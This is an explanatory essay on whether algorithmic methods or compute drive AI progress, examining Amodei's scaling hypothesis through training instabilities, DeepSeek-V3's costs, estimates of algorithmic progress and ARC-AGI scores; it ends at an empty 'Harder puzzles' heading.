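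Amodei's word "laminar" comes from the study of fluids, where it describes flow in smooth layers without turbulence. In a network, it corresponds to keeping the signals going forward and the corrections coming back at a manageable size, so that extra layers and extra steps are useful. The comparison is loose, but it fits the step-size example in that larger steps help up to a point and then make training unstable, much as a fluid becomes turbulent when it flows too fast.

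### Loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss during a training run that had been going well. Sometimes the loss comes back down by itself, and sometimes the run never recovers. When a run occupies thousands of processors for weeks, either outcome can waste a lot of processor time.

Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, is the best-known early case. In 2022 Aakanksha Chowdhery and colleagues reported that its loss spiked about 20 times during training, at irregular intervals, even though they had limited the size of each update. Their smaller models had not shown the problem. After each spike, the team restarted from a copy of the model saved about 100 steps earlier and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data.

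To test whether bad text in the skipped batches caused the spikes, the team trained on the same batches from a different saved copy of the model, and the loss didn't spike. The spikes seemed to occur only when a particular batch coincided with a particular state of the parameters. Skipping data let the run finish, but it didn't explain the spikes or prevent new ones.

### Reproducing large-scale failures in small models

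*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that two failures seen in very large training runs also appear in small transformers at high learning rates, where studying them takes less compute. The paper examines slow divergence, in which training gradually goes wrong, rather than sudden spikes like PaLM's. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues trained the small models at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3.

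The first problem concerns attention scores, which a transformer computes by multiplying queries by keys. Scores of 2 and 1 for two tokens give weights of 73% and 27%, but scores of 20 and 10 give the first token 99.995%. Small changes to such large scores hardly affect the weights, so training gets almost no signal about whether the other token matters. The solution was to normalize queries and keys before multiplying them. With this change, a model of 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully even at a learning rate of 0.3.

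The second failure usually came late in training. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, exponentiates the scores, and divides by their sum, Z, to get probabilities. Subtracting 50 from every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss doesn't control the scores' overall level, and they can drift to very large negative numbers. Chowdhery and colleagues had added a small penalty to PaLM's loss, 0.0001 × (log Z)², to keep log Z near zero, and the same penalty fixed the problem in the small models.

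Wortsman and colleagues also found that, without normalized queries and keys, larger models became unstable at lower learning rates. A learning rate that works for a small model may therefore destabilize a large one. They used the growth of attention scores in smaller models to predict that a larger model would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, then trained it and confirmed the prediction.

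The researchers measured an obstacle, predicted when it would stop a larger model from learning, and had a remedy that wasn't specific to any subject. The weak reading of Amodei's hypothesis needs this kind of advance evidence.

### Kimi K2

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, had the same problem with attention scores at a far larger scale. Most layers of this mixture-of-experts model contain many separate subnetworks but use only a few for each token, so only about 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters are active at a time. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly ten times GPT-3's compute.

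Moonshot used Muon, an optimizer (a procedure for correcting the parameters). Most parameters in a network form matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Adam adjusts each number separately, while Muon treats the matrix as a whole and makes the correction about equally strong in every direction the matrix can act in. In earlier experiments, Moonshot had found that models trained with Muon learned more from the same amount of text than models trained with AdamW.

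In a trial with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, the largest attention score under plain Muon soon passed 1,000. *Kimi K2* (2025), the model's technical report, hypothesizes that Muon is prone to this because its corrections are strong in all directions, while Adam's are strong in only a few. Muon's corrections are therefore more likely to line up with a direction in which the matrix is already strong and make it stronger. Attention compounds the effect because it multiplies queries by keys, so doubling the strength of both matrices that produce them can quadruple the scores.

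The evidence for this is partial. Moonshot found that Muon spread the strength of an earlier model's matrices over more directions than Adam did, but the claim that corrections line up with existing strong directions is still a guess.

Normalizing queries and keys, the cure from 2023, didn't suit Kimi K2. To save memory, the model stores its keys in compressed form and never fully writes them out when answering, so there is nothing to normalize. Capping the scores was possible, but the queries and keys could still grow behind the cap. Moonshot therefore invented a method called QK-Clip, which works as follows:

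1. Muon makes its ordinary correction to the parameters.
2. The program looks up the largest attention score that each head produced on the current batch. A head is one of the parallel attention operations within a layer.
3. If the score is 100 or less, the program leaves that head alone.
4. If the score is higher, the program divides 100 by it to get a factor γ.
5. It multiplies the head's query and key matrices by √γ each, which reduces the scores by a factor of γ.

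For a score of 400, γ is 0.25, so the program halves both matrices and the score returns to 100. All the heads in a layer share the part of the key that carries information about word position. Shrinking that part for one head would affect the others, so the program leaves it unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the query by the full γ.

During the full run, the largest scores quickly rose to 100 and stayed there, then fell to a normal range after about 30% of training. In the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the heads needed clipping at least once, and none needed it after that. Moonshot published the unsmoothed loss for every step except those at the very beginning, and the curve has no spikes.

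Proving that clipping prevented spikes would require a second full-size run without it, which Moonshot didn't do. It did compare two models of 3 billion parameters, one clipped at a much stricter limit of 30 and one without clipping, and their loss curves were almost the same. This small test suggests that clipping does no harm, and the trial with 53 billion parameters shows that the problem it guards against does occur.

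QK-Clip doesn't always work. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another large model trained with Muon, describes preliminary experiments in which the rule kept shrinking a shared key matrix faster than training could restore it, until its weights were close to zero. This may have happened because several heads triggered reductions of the same matrix. Ten reductions of 10% each would shrink its weights to about 35% of their original values. The Kimi team had avoided this problem by not applying QK-Clip to the shared part of the key.

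QK-Clip fits the weak reading very well because it removes an obstruction and seems to add nothing else. But the problem occurred much less often with AdamW, so it came largely from Moonshot's choice of Muon as the optimizer, and the clip is worth using only if Muon is worth using.

### How much a better optimizer saves

Papers on new optimizers often claim that they train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of these comparisons used a badly tuned AdamW. They tested eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, and sometimes sixteen. They tuned each optimizer's settings separately on the smaller models and used the results to predict good settings for the largest.

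The speed-up here is the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number the new optimizer needs. If AdamW needs 13 billion tokens and the new optimizer needs 10 billion, the speed-up is 1.3.

| Model size | Speed-up of the best new optimizers over a well-tuned AdamW |
|---|---|
| 130 million parameters | Up to 1.4 |
| 300 to 520 million | About 1.3 |
| 1.2 billion | About 1.1 |
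| 7 billion (predicted, Muon only) | Slightly worse than AdamW |

The poor baselines explain much of the difference from earlier claims. Researchers had copied a popular recipe from GPT-3 for models of about 100 million parameters, and changing only its learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. Using the same settings for every optimizer is also unfair, because Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1.

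Researchers can also mislead themselves by stopping early, because the loss curves of two optimizers may cross several times as the learning rate falls. Some settings reduced the loss quickly at first but then levelled off at a higher loss than the others.

At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's remaining advantage had almost no practical effect. After training on 193 billion tokens, the AdamW model averaged 67.15 on a set of language tests, and the Muon model averaged 66.98. The 1.1-times speed-up also measures only the reduction in training text. Muon needs extra arithmetic at each step, and although good software can keep this overhead below 10%, an overhead close to 10% would cancel nearly all of the saving.

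These results favour the strong reading of Amodei's hypothesis, at least for optimizers invented after AdamW. The advantage of these optimizers shrank with scale, unlike the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grew. A laboratory without the newer optimizers could have matched the largest models in the study by using about 10% more text.

Moonshot probably didn't make a mistake. Wen and colleagues tested nothing above 1.2 billion parameters, and their prediction for 7 billion comes from a curve fitted to 16 runs and assumes 20 tokens per parameter. Kimi K2 had nearly 500 tokens per active parameter, and in the study the advantage of Muon and similar optimizers grew with the amount of text, although two others overtook Muon when text was plentiful. However, Wen and colleagues criticise Moonshot's earlier evidence for Muon because Moonshot used only the Chinchilla proportion and judged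 some runs before they had finished. Moonshot reports no AdamW run at Kimi K2's size, so nobody outside the company can say how much Muon saved.

A second benchmark, by Semenov and colleagues (2025), produced a different ranking, in which two refinements of Adam beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the much smaller batches in the Semenov group's most carefully tuned experiments, since small batches favour optimizers that average out noise. If they are right, the best optimizer depends partly on how many processors a laboratory has, because keeping many processors busy requires large batches.

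### Changing the residual connection

DeepSeek's work on hyper-connections also began with a promising method that became unstable at scale. An ordinary residual connection carries one stream of signals from layer to layer. Hyper-connections, which other researchers had proposed in 2024, carry several streams side by side and let the network learn how to mix them at every layer. In a preliminary test by Xie and colleagues, hyper-connections lowered the loss by 0.027, and the mixing alone accounted for 0.022 of that.

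The mixing breaks the guarantee that early signals arrive unchanged. Each layer multiplies the streams by a small learned matrix, and the effects compound. In a model of 27 billion parameters, Xie and colleagues found that the combined matrices could amplify a signal by a factor of up to about 3,000, compared with 1 for an ordinary residual connection. The loss rose unexpectedly around step 12,000, and the corrections to the model's weights were erratic at the same time.

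Their solution requires every number in the matrix to be zero or positive, and every row and column to add up to 1, so the streams can mix without being amplified. Suppose two streams carry signals of 10 and 2, and the matrix keeps 90% of each and moves 10% to the other. The new signals are 9.2 and 2.8, which still add up to 12. Multiplying two such matrices gives another with the same property, so the total stays the same at any depth. To enforce the rule, the program rescales the rows and columns in turn until the sums are close to 1. With four streams, training took 6.7% longer.

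Xie and colleagues report that the constrained version trains stably at scale and keeps the performance advantage. DeepSeek then used this version in its next series of models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). This shows that DeepSeek has some confidence in the method, though a company's use of its own method is weaker evidence than an independent comparison.

Others soon found shortcomings and proposed alternatives. *KromHC* (2026) points out that the rescaling doesn't guarantee sums of exactly 1 and needs specially written software to run fast. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) accepts that the constraint restores stability but argues that it limits what the network can represent. Moonshot took a different approach in Kimi K3, replacing standard residual connections with a design called Attention Residuals, as *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*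 reports.

Muon and hyper-connections each created an obstruction that a second invention then removed. This differs from the usual picture, in which older designs contain the obstructions and inventions remove them. Amodei can fairly say that the second step is just good conditioning, but somebody took the first step because they expected a new method to matter.

### When a plateau is a training fault

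Amodei told Fridman in 2024 that models had sometimes seemed to level off because of numerical problems, until researchers "found the right unblocker". He named no model and gave no figures, but the claim is credible. Baidu's speech network stopped improving at seven layers until the team added normalization, and Kaiming He's 56-layer network did worse than a shallower one.

Such a fault can occur without a spike or any other visible warning. Wortsman and colleagues found that slopes get smaller in larger models, while ε in Adam's formula usually stays at a default such as 10⁻⁸. If a parameter's typical slope also shrinks to 10⁻⁸, Adam moves it only half as far as intended. The larger model then learns too slowly, which shows up only as a bend in the curve of loss against model size.

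So a plateau alone can't refute Amodei's hypothesis, though blaming a stability problem could excuse any failure. Amodei's memory may also be selective. Researchers tend to remember a plateau as a stability problem if a stability fix ended it, and they may attribute the others to data or architecture. A better test would be for a laboratory to list every plateau in its records and count how many a stability fix ended.

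He's argument can help diagnose a new plateau. A larger network can usually imitate a smaller one, so if it has a higher loss on the same training text, the training procedure is at fault. Equal losses are harder to interpret, because either a hidden fault kept the larger network from learning more or little remained to learn.

To produce convincing evidence against the hypothesis, a laboratory would therefore need to train models at five or more sizes on plenty of fresh text, tuning the learning rate and other settings separately for each. It would record attention scores and the sizes of signals and corrections throughout, and decide beforehand which values count as healthy. It would also need reason to think that the loss could still fall, for example because another kind of system predicted the same text better. If the measurements stayed healthy, the known remedies made no difference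 and the largest models still failed to improve, numerical trouble would be a poor explanation.

A defender could still suggest that some unidentified obstruction is holding back progress. Critics could then fairly ask what measurement would reveal it and how much removing it should lower the loss. Wortsman and colleagues made a similarly specific prediction when they named the learning rate at which a larger model would fail. If progress resumed only after adding a component built for one subject, such as a separate module for arithmetic, that would count against even the weak reading.

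## DeepSeek-V3 and what new methods are worth

Amodei told Patel in 2026 that new methods don't matter very much, yet leading AI companies, including his own, pay people to look for them. Both can make sense if methods can substitute for compute, because methods would then be worth a lot of money even if nobody strictly needed them. A laboratory that learns to train the same model with half the compute gains as much as one that doubles its processors, and finding the method may be cheaper.

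DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known test of this idea. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in December 2024 and reported that training had cost less than $6 million. A month later the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and Nvidia's share price fell about 17%. Some investors apparently concluded that clever engineering had removed the need for huge chip orders.

### How DeepSeek-V3 saves compute, memory and time

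Like Kimi K2, V3 is a mixture-of-experts transformer. It has 671 billion parameters. According to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a small router in each mixture-of-experts layer picks 8 of 256 experts for every token. Each token therefore uses about 37 billion parameters, or one eighteenth of the model.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the procedure. The router gives each expert a score between 0 and 1 for how well it suits the token, sends the token to the eight highest scorers, and adds up their outputs in proportion to their scores. The router and the experts learn during training which tokens each expert handles, without anyone assigning an expert to a subject such as French or algebra.

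Without correction, a router may send most tokens to a few experts, leaving the processors that hold the others idle. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use to the loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek kept only a tiny penalty and gave each expert an adjustable bonus, which is added to its score when the router chooses experts. After every training step, the program lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. Suppose an overloaded expert scores 0.60 and an underused one 0.58. If the underused expert's bonus is 0.03 higher, the router sends the token to it, but the program still weights its output by the original score of 0.58.

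DeepSeek didn't invent mixtures of experts. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that Google used one for translation in 2020 and that the French company Mistral used one in its Mixtral model, so V3's architecture was not a sudden breakthrough.

V3 also needs less memory for attention because, like Kimi K2, it stores keys and values in compressed form. For each token, each layer keeps one short list of numbers instead of a separate key and value for every attention head. With V3's settings, this list has 576 numbers, compared with 32,768 for ordinary attention. The compression mainly makes the model cheaper to run, but it also helps with reinforcement learning, which requires generating a very large number of answers.

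DeepSeek saved time by doing most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. But an 8-bit format has at most 256 values. A program normally rescales a whole table so that the largest number just fits, and if that number is a million times larger than the others, they round to zero. DeepSeek rescaled the numbers in small groups, so an outlier could reduce the precision of only its own group. The company also found that its chips added up long lists of products too imprecisely, with errors of nearly 2% in one test, so it moved the running total to a more precise format after every 128 products. In two trials of about a trillion tokens each, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers.

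Sending data between machines would have taken about as long as the calculations, so DeepSeek also wrote software that does both at once. This software and the 8-bit arithmetic let the same chips do more operations per hour. They don't reduce the number of operations, so a count in FLOP doesn't show the gain.

All of these methods remove general obstacles, so they fit the weak reading of Amodei's hypothesis. The question is how much they were worth.

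### What the $5.6 million paid for

The usual formula gives V3's pretraining compute, with N as the number of parameters each token uses:

C = 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about ten times GPT-3's compute. A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 to train on the same text. The compute multiplier is less than 18, because such a model would also have been better.

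Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, is a fairer comparison. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens with every parameter active, which took about 11 times V3's compute. DeepSeek reports that V3 did better than all other open models on its tests. But the two companies trained their models on different text, and Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says the Llama model is widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. V3's methods were therefore probably worth less than a factor of 11 in compute against a good competitor.

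DeepSeek breaks down the cost as follows, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each H800, the Nvidia chip it used:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer passages | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

These figures are at least consistent with one another. Dividing the compute by the pretraining hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly a third of the H800's advertised maximum for 16-bit numbers and a sixth of its maximum for 8-bit ones. A well-run cluster can reach that speed. But outsiders can't check how many tokens DeepSeek used, so the calculation doesn't prove the bill is right.

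DeepSeek says the $5.6 million total excludes earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries and probably the cost of training another model. During post-training, V3 learned from the reasoning of a model in the R1 series. The total includes only 5,000 chip-hours for post-training, far too few to have also trained that model if it needed anything like the 100,000 that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. The $5.6 million is what it would cost to repeat the final run if you already knew what to do.

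### Amodei's reply

Amodei responded in January 2025 with the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, in which he argued that the United States should keep restricting chip sales to China. As the head of a competing company, he also had an interest in making DeepSeek's achievement look ordinary.

Amodei describes methods as compute multipliers that shift the scaling curve. In his illustration, a $10 million model solves 40% of important coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%. With a method that has a multiplier of 2, a $5 million model solves the same 40%. He says every leading company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and occasionally very large ones of about 10.

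According to Amodei, companies spend everything they save on training a smarter model, because a smarter model is worth so much. With a multiplier of 4, a company with $100 million could train the old model for $25 million, but it will spend the full $100 million on a model that would previously have cost $400 million. On his illustrative scale, the new model would score about 72% on the coding tasks, up from 60% for the old one.

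A 2020 paper from his team at OpenAI put the shift at a factor of 1.68 per year, and he guesses that it had reached about 4 by 2025. He notes that the older figure leaves out hardware and how efficiently companies use it, so his 4 seems to include some of both.

Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before V3 for a few tens of millions of dollars, so at Amodei's rate an equally good model should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He judges V3 to be about a factor of 2 behind Sonnet on the curve, so he calls a cost one-eighth of Sonnet's "totally normal". He didn't disclose Sonnet's exact cost. If it was $30 million, the trend price for V3 would be about $3.8 million, which is less than DeepSeek's $5.6 million. At $50 million, the trend price would be about $6.3 million, slightly more than V3 cost. His claim that V3 was near the trend is convincing, but whether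 it was "on-trend at best" depends on numbers that only Anthropic can check.

Amodei calls V3 "the real innovation" and finds it more interesting than R1. He names its attention memory and mixture of experts as its best parts.

### Does the essay soften the 2017 thesis?

A multiplier is the kind of gain the strong reading allows. Amodei also expected American and Chinese laboratories to adopt DeepSeek's methods soon. If methods spread quickly and chips don't, compute decides which company leads, even when methods cause much of the progress. That would be a sensible meaning for "doesn't matter very much", although he hasn't put it that way.

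A rate of 4x a year is harder to reconcile with the slogan. It compounds to 256x in four years, and nobody who believes in scaling would say that 256 times as much compute doesn't matter very much. The essay considerably softens the thesis that methods hardly matter. In its version, methods may matter as much as compute, but the two can be exchanged for each other.

Amodei separately describes a few changes as shifts of paradigm, in which companies begin to scale something new. His example is using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, where spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. A year later he told Patel that reinforcement learning was "just the same" as pretraining. He can say this because his list includes a scalable objective, but someone still had to work out how to make that objective work for language models.

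### Estimates of the yearly rate

Amodei's figure of 1.68 comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. Efficiency doubled every 16 months, which is a factor of 2^(12/16), or 1.68, per year. The result concerns one task at one level of accuracy. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) shows that choosing a lower or higher level of accuracy could change such an estimate by a factor of about ten.

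For language, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and each token counts for more every year:

L = A/(N × e^(aY))^α + B/(D × e^(bY))^β

Y is the number of years since a starting date, and a and b are the yearly growth rates of effective model size and effective data. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the combined rate is a + b. The fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months. That means it falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3.

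This approach can't easily separate the effect of new methods from that of more compute, because methods improved and compute grew over the same years. It also can't distinguish a better algorithm from better text. And it treats progress as the same at every scale, so it values the transformer at a fixed factor of about 7, whereas experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the factor grows with compute.

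Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took another route. They first combined 38 tests into a single capability score, so that they could compare old and new models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k uses three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in compute but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

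The estimate's weakness is k, which is based on only 12 models. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a yearly factor of 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20. A lower k means that the same increase in compute improves results less, so the formula attributes more of the progress to methods. Including statistical uncertainty, the yearly factor ranges from 1, which would mean no progress in methods, to 50.

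The highest of these estimates comes from MIRI, the institute whose approach to safety Amodei criticised in 2017. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) estimates how quickly the compute others need to reach an existing level of ability falls. For each of several scores on a combined index of tests, he lists the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. The compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year on the median line and by 57 on his weighted average, which he rounds to 60.

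One line, which covers less than seven months, implies a factor of about 30,000 a year, and another implies 2. Shah took this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable, and suspected that Llama 3.1 and xAI's Grok 3 were largely responsible for the result. Scher removed both models and still got a median of 16 and an average of 44. Shah withdrew that objection and agreed that 3 is too low for catching up. Scher's own best guess is 20, with a range from 2 to 200.

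Catching up can be much faster than advancing the frontier, because a new small model can learn from the answers of an older large one, and the large model's compute is left out of the new model's total. Higher running costs also offset some of the saving. Scher compares two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released 7.5 months apart. The newer one performs better with about a tenth of the training compute, but it costs more to use because it writes much longer answers.

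| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match one image classifier | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Compute to reach the same loss on text | 2.7 |
| Amodei's guess | Cost of the same ability | 4 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Progress of leading models beyond what compute explains | 6 |
| Scher's median | Least compute to repeat a known result | 16 |

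Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that all training becomes 10 times as efficient each year, with a probable range of 2 to 50, but casts doubt on whether algorithms can explain so much. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10 times a year, V3's methods would be nearly a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. But both models are transformers, and V3's known improvements don't come close to accounting for that. Better data probably explains much of the gap. If so, that part of the gain comes from an ingredient on Amodei's list, though choosing the data also takes ingenuity.

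### Dividing the credit

Suppose methods improve by a factor of 3 a year and laboratories use 5 times as much compute. Effective compute, the amount that would have given the same result with the old methods, then grows by a factor of 15. On a logarithmic scale, the share from methods is:

ln 3 / (ln 3 + ln 5) = 1.10 / 2.71 ≈ 41%

| Yearly factor from methods | Growth in effective compute | Share from methods | Share from compute |
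|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 8.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 15 | 41% | 59% |
| 6 | 30 | 53% | 47% |
| 10 | 50 | 59% | 41% |

Methods contribute more than half whenever their rate is above 5. None of the rows supports the claim that methods hardly matter, though the first comes closest. Scher's rate doesn't belong in this table because it describes followers, while the compute figure describes leaders.

These shares overstate the contribution of new methods if a method's value grows with scale. In the fitted curves, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows fivefold each year, that advantage grows by a factor of about 1.8 a year without any new invention. If the measured factor of 3 included all of this growth, new methods would account for a factor of only about 1.6, and their share would fall from 41% to 18%.

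### Finding methods takes compute

The division also wrongly treats methods and compute as separate inputs, since testing a method takes compute. DeepSeek tested 8-bit arithmetic by training models with about 2.4 billion and 21 billion active parameters on roughly a trillion tokens each. If it trained each model once with 8-bit and once with 16-bit numbers, the trials used about 8% as much compute as V3's whole pretraining, all to check one technique that worked. DeepSeek made similar comparisons for other parts of the design, and nobody outside the company knows how many ideas failed.

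Amodei cites press reports, without vouching for them, that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, worth about $1 billion. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for V3. If all 50,000 were as fast as an H800, they could have supplied V3's chip-hours in a little over two days. Amodei says that both DeepSeek and American companies use the extra chips to develop ideas, and sometimes to train larger models that aren't ready yet. The companies also need chips to serve customers, so not all of the extra chips go to research.

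Experiments need so much compute because small ones can mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The newer optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested lost most of their advantage at larger scale. Other ideas show their value only at large scale. Training GPT-2 to reason by reinforcement learning would probably have been a waste of time, so a laboratory limited to models of that size might have rejected a method that later became essential.

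Suppose six independent methods each have a multiplier of 1.2, which together give a factor of 3. If a laboratory with half the compute for experiments could find only three of them, it would get a factor of 1.7. Its slower progress would look like a lack of ideas, even though it resulted from having fewer chips. Amodei could therefore fairly credit compute with part of the gains from methods.

But new methods also let a lab do more with its compute. V3's mixture of experts and 8-bit arithmetic let DeepSeek run its next experiments with less compute, just as Baidu's faster software let its speech team try more designs. Developing new methods also takes more than chips. Amodei guessed that the big American companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, yet he credited its "very talented engineers" with genuine innovations.

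Which input is scarcer matters because AI systems may soon do much of the research themselves, which would multiply the number of researchers without adding any chips. If people are the bottleneck, methods could improve much faster, and the improved systems would speed up research again. But the extra researchers would mostly wait for processors if experiments are the bottleneck. Epoch AI leans towards experiments but doesn't rule out people, since better training data may need fewer large experiments than a new architecture does. It also observes that models kept improving over a recent year in which training compute grew little, which is hard to explain if compute is the only limit on better methods.

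## The ARC-AGI puzzles and whether the list is sufficient

A model can do better without extra training compute if it spends longer on each answer or if its developer gives it better software to use. Neither method appears in any known version of Amodei's list. Both have had large effects on scores on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. The tests therefore bear on whether the list is sufficient, meaning whether a developer who supplies everything on it will get a generally capable system.

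### How a puzzle works

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Suppose the first grid in each pair contains several blue shapes, and the second is identical except that the largest shape is red. Most people see the rule within seconds and colour the largest shape in the new grid red, even if no example contained a shape like it.

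The rules involve only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles helps little. Developers can practise on a public collection, but the scores that count come from hidden sets of 100 puzzles each, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*.

The design follows from an unusual definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines it as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does. A system that plays chess brilliantly after a billion practice games has a skill but hasn't shown that it learns efficiently.

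The puzzles, though, cover only a narrow range of new problems. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that each puzzle has a single correct answer, which the solver gets by finding the simplest rule that fits. Planning a career or a military campaign isn't like that. A low score is therefore stronger evidence that a system is missing something than a high score is that nothing is missing.

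### Four years of almost no progress

GPT-3 scored 0% on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024 (Chollet, quoted in Willison, 2024). GPT-4, released between the two, had used roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute as GPT-3. The later models did far better than GPT-3 on school exams and programming tests, so ARC looked like a clear case where more of Amodei's ingredients didn't help.

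Part of the flat stretch may come from the scoring, which requires every square of the answer to be right. If a model got each square right 95% of the time, independently, it would get a whole grid of 100 squares right 0.6% of the time. At 99% per square, that rises to 37%, and at 99.9%, to 90%. Real errors aren't independent, but models could still have improved for years with little effect on their scores.

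Size wasn't the main obstacle, though. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, gave its top paper award for 2025 to the Tiny Recursive Model, which scored about 45% with about 7 million parameters. GPT-3 has 25,000 times as many. The tiny model keeps a draft answer and a separate working memory, and repeatedly applies the same small network to improve both.

Another prize winner, CompressARC, had no pretraining. It trains a network only on the puzzle it is solving, looking for the shortest description that reproduces the grids. This approach suits the puzzles well because the answer follows from the simplest rule. CompressARC scored between 20% and 34%.

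These small systems are a problem for the strong reading of Amodei's hypothesis because clever methods did what a huge increase in pretraining had not. But they can't hold a conversation or write a program, and on the harder ARC-AGI-2 the tiny model scored about 8% and CompressARC about 4%.

### Amodei's explanations for a plateau

When Patel asked in 2023 what could explain a plateau, Amodei listed shortages of data or compute, the wrong architecture and, as a last resort, a loss function that gives too little weight to a few essential tokens.

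Suppose a program has 1,000 tokens and a total loss of 1,000. Five of the tokens decide whether the program works, and the model gives the right choice a 50% chance at each. Raising those chances to 99% would lower the total loss by only 3.4, about a third of 1%, but it would raise the chance of getting all five right from 3% to 95%. The model could lower the loss more by getting slightly better at predicting variable names and comments.

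Amodei's remedy in that case was reinforcement learning. He didn't expect to need it, because the tasks the models failed at no longer seemed to him different in kind from the tasks they could do. ARC was probably the best counterexample available at the time.

Later results partly support both Chollet and Amodei. Pretraining alone had barely raised ARC scores, as Chollet would have expected, and they rose sharply once labs added the remedy Amodei had named. His list is consistent with this result because it includes a suitable objective without specifying which one. Anyone who read the list as advice to keep enlarging GPT-3 would have been wrong about ARC.

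### Compute spent on answers

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored at most 32% on ARC-AGI-1. In December 2024 a preview of its successor, o3, scored 75.7%, and a version that used 172 times as much compute on its answers scored 87.5%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

A reasoning model can use more compute on a puzzle by writing a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. A developer can also have it make many attempts and pick the most common answer. Neither method changes the model's parameters, so the gain from 75.7% to 87.5% took no further training. The snowflake analogy doesn't cover this kind of gain, because a snowflake stops growing when it leaves the chamber.

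Willison notes in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that the cheaper setting cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, about $17 each, and solved 82.8% of them. The other setting used 172 times as much compute and solved 91.5%. OpenAI didn't disclose its price, but if price rose in proportion to compute, it would be about $1.15 million. On both the public and the hidden puzzles, the extra compute roughly halved the errors, which works out at about 9% fewer errors each time the compute doubled.

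According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, scores typically level off as a model's thinking time grows. The level they reach depends on the model, so training still matters.

It is hard to divide the credit between RL, which Amodei's list covers, and compute spent on answers, which it doesn't. RL taught these models to make good use of a long answer, so each is worth more with the other. Another difficulty is that OpenAI had trained the preview on the public ARC puzzles. That practice must have helped somewhat, but nobody outside the company can say how much. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version from the preview.

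Searching can help a model that hasn't had this training. The researcher Jeremy Berman got the best score before o3, 53%, with an ordinary language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. His software had the model propose solutions, ran them as code, and used the most promising ones to produce new candidates.

### Harder puzzles

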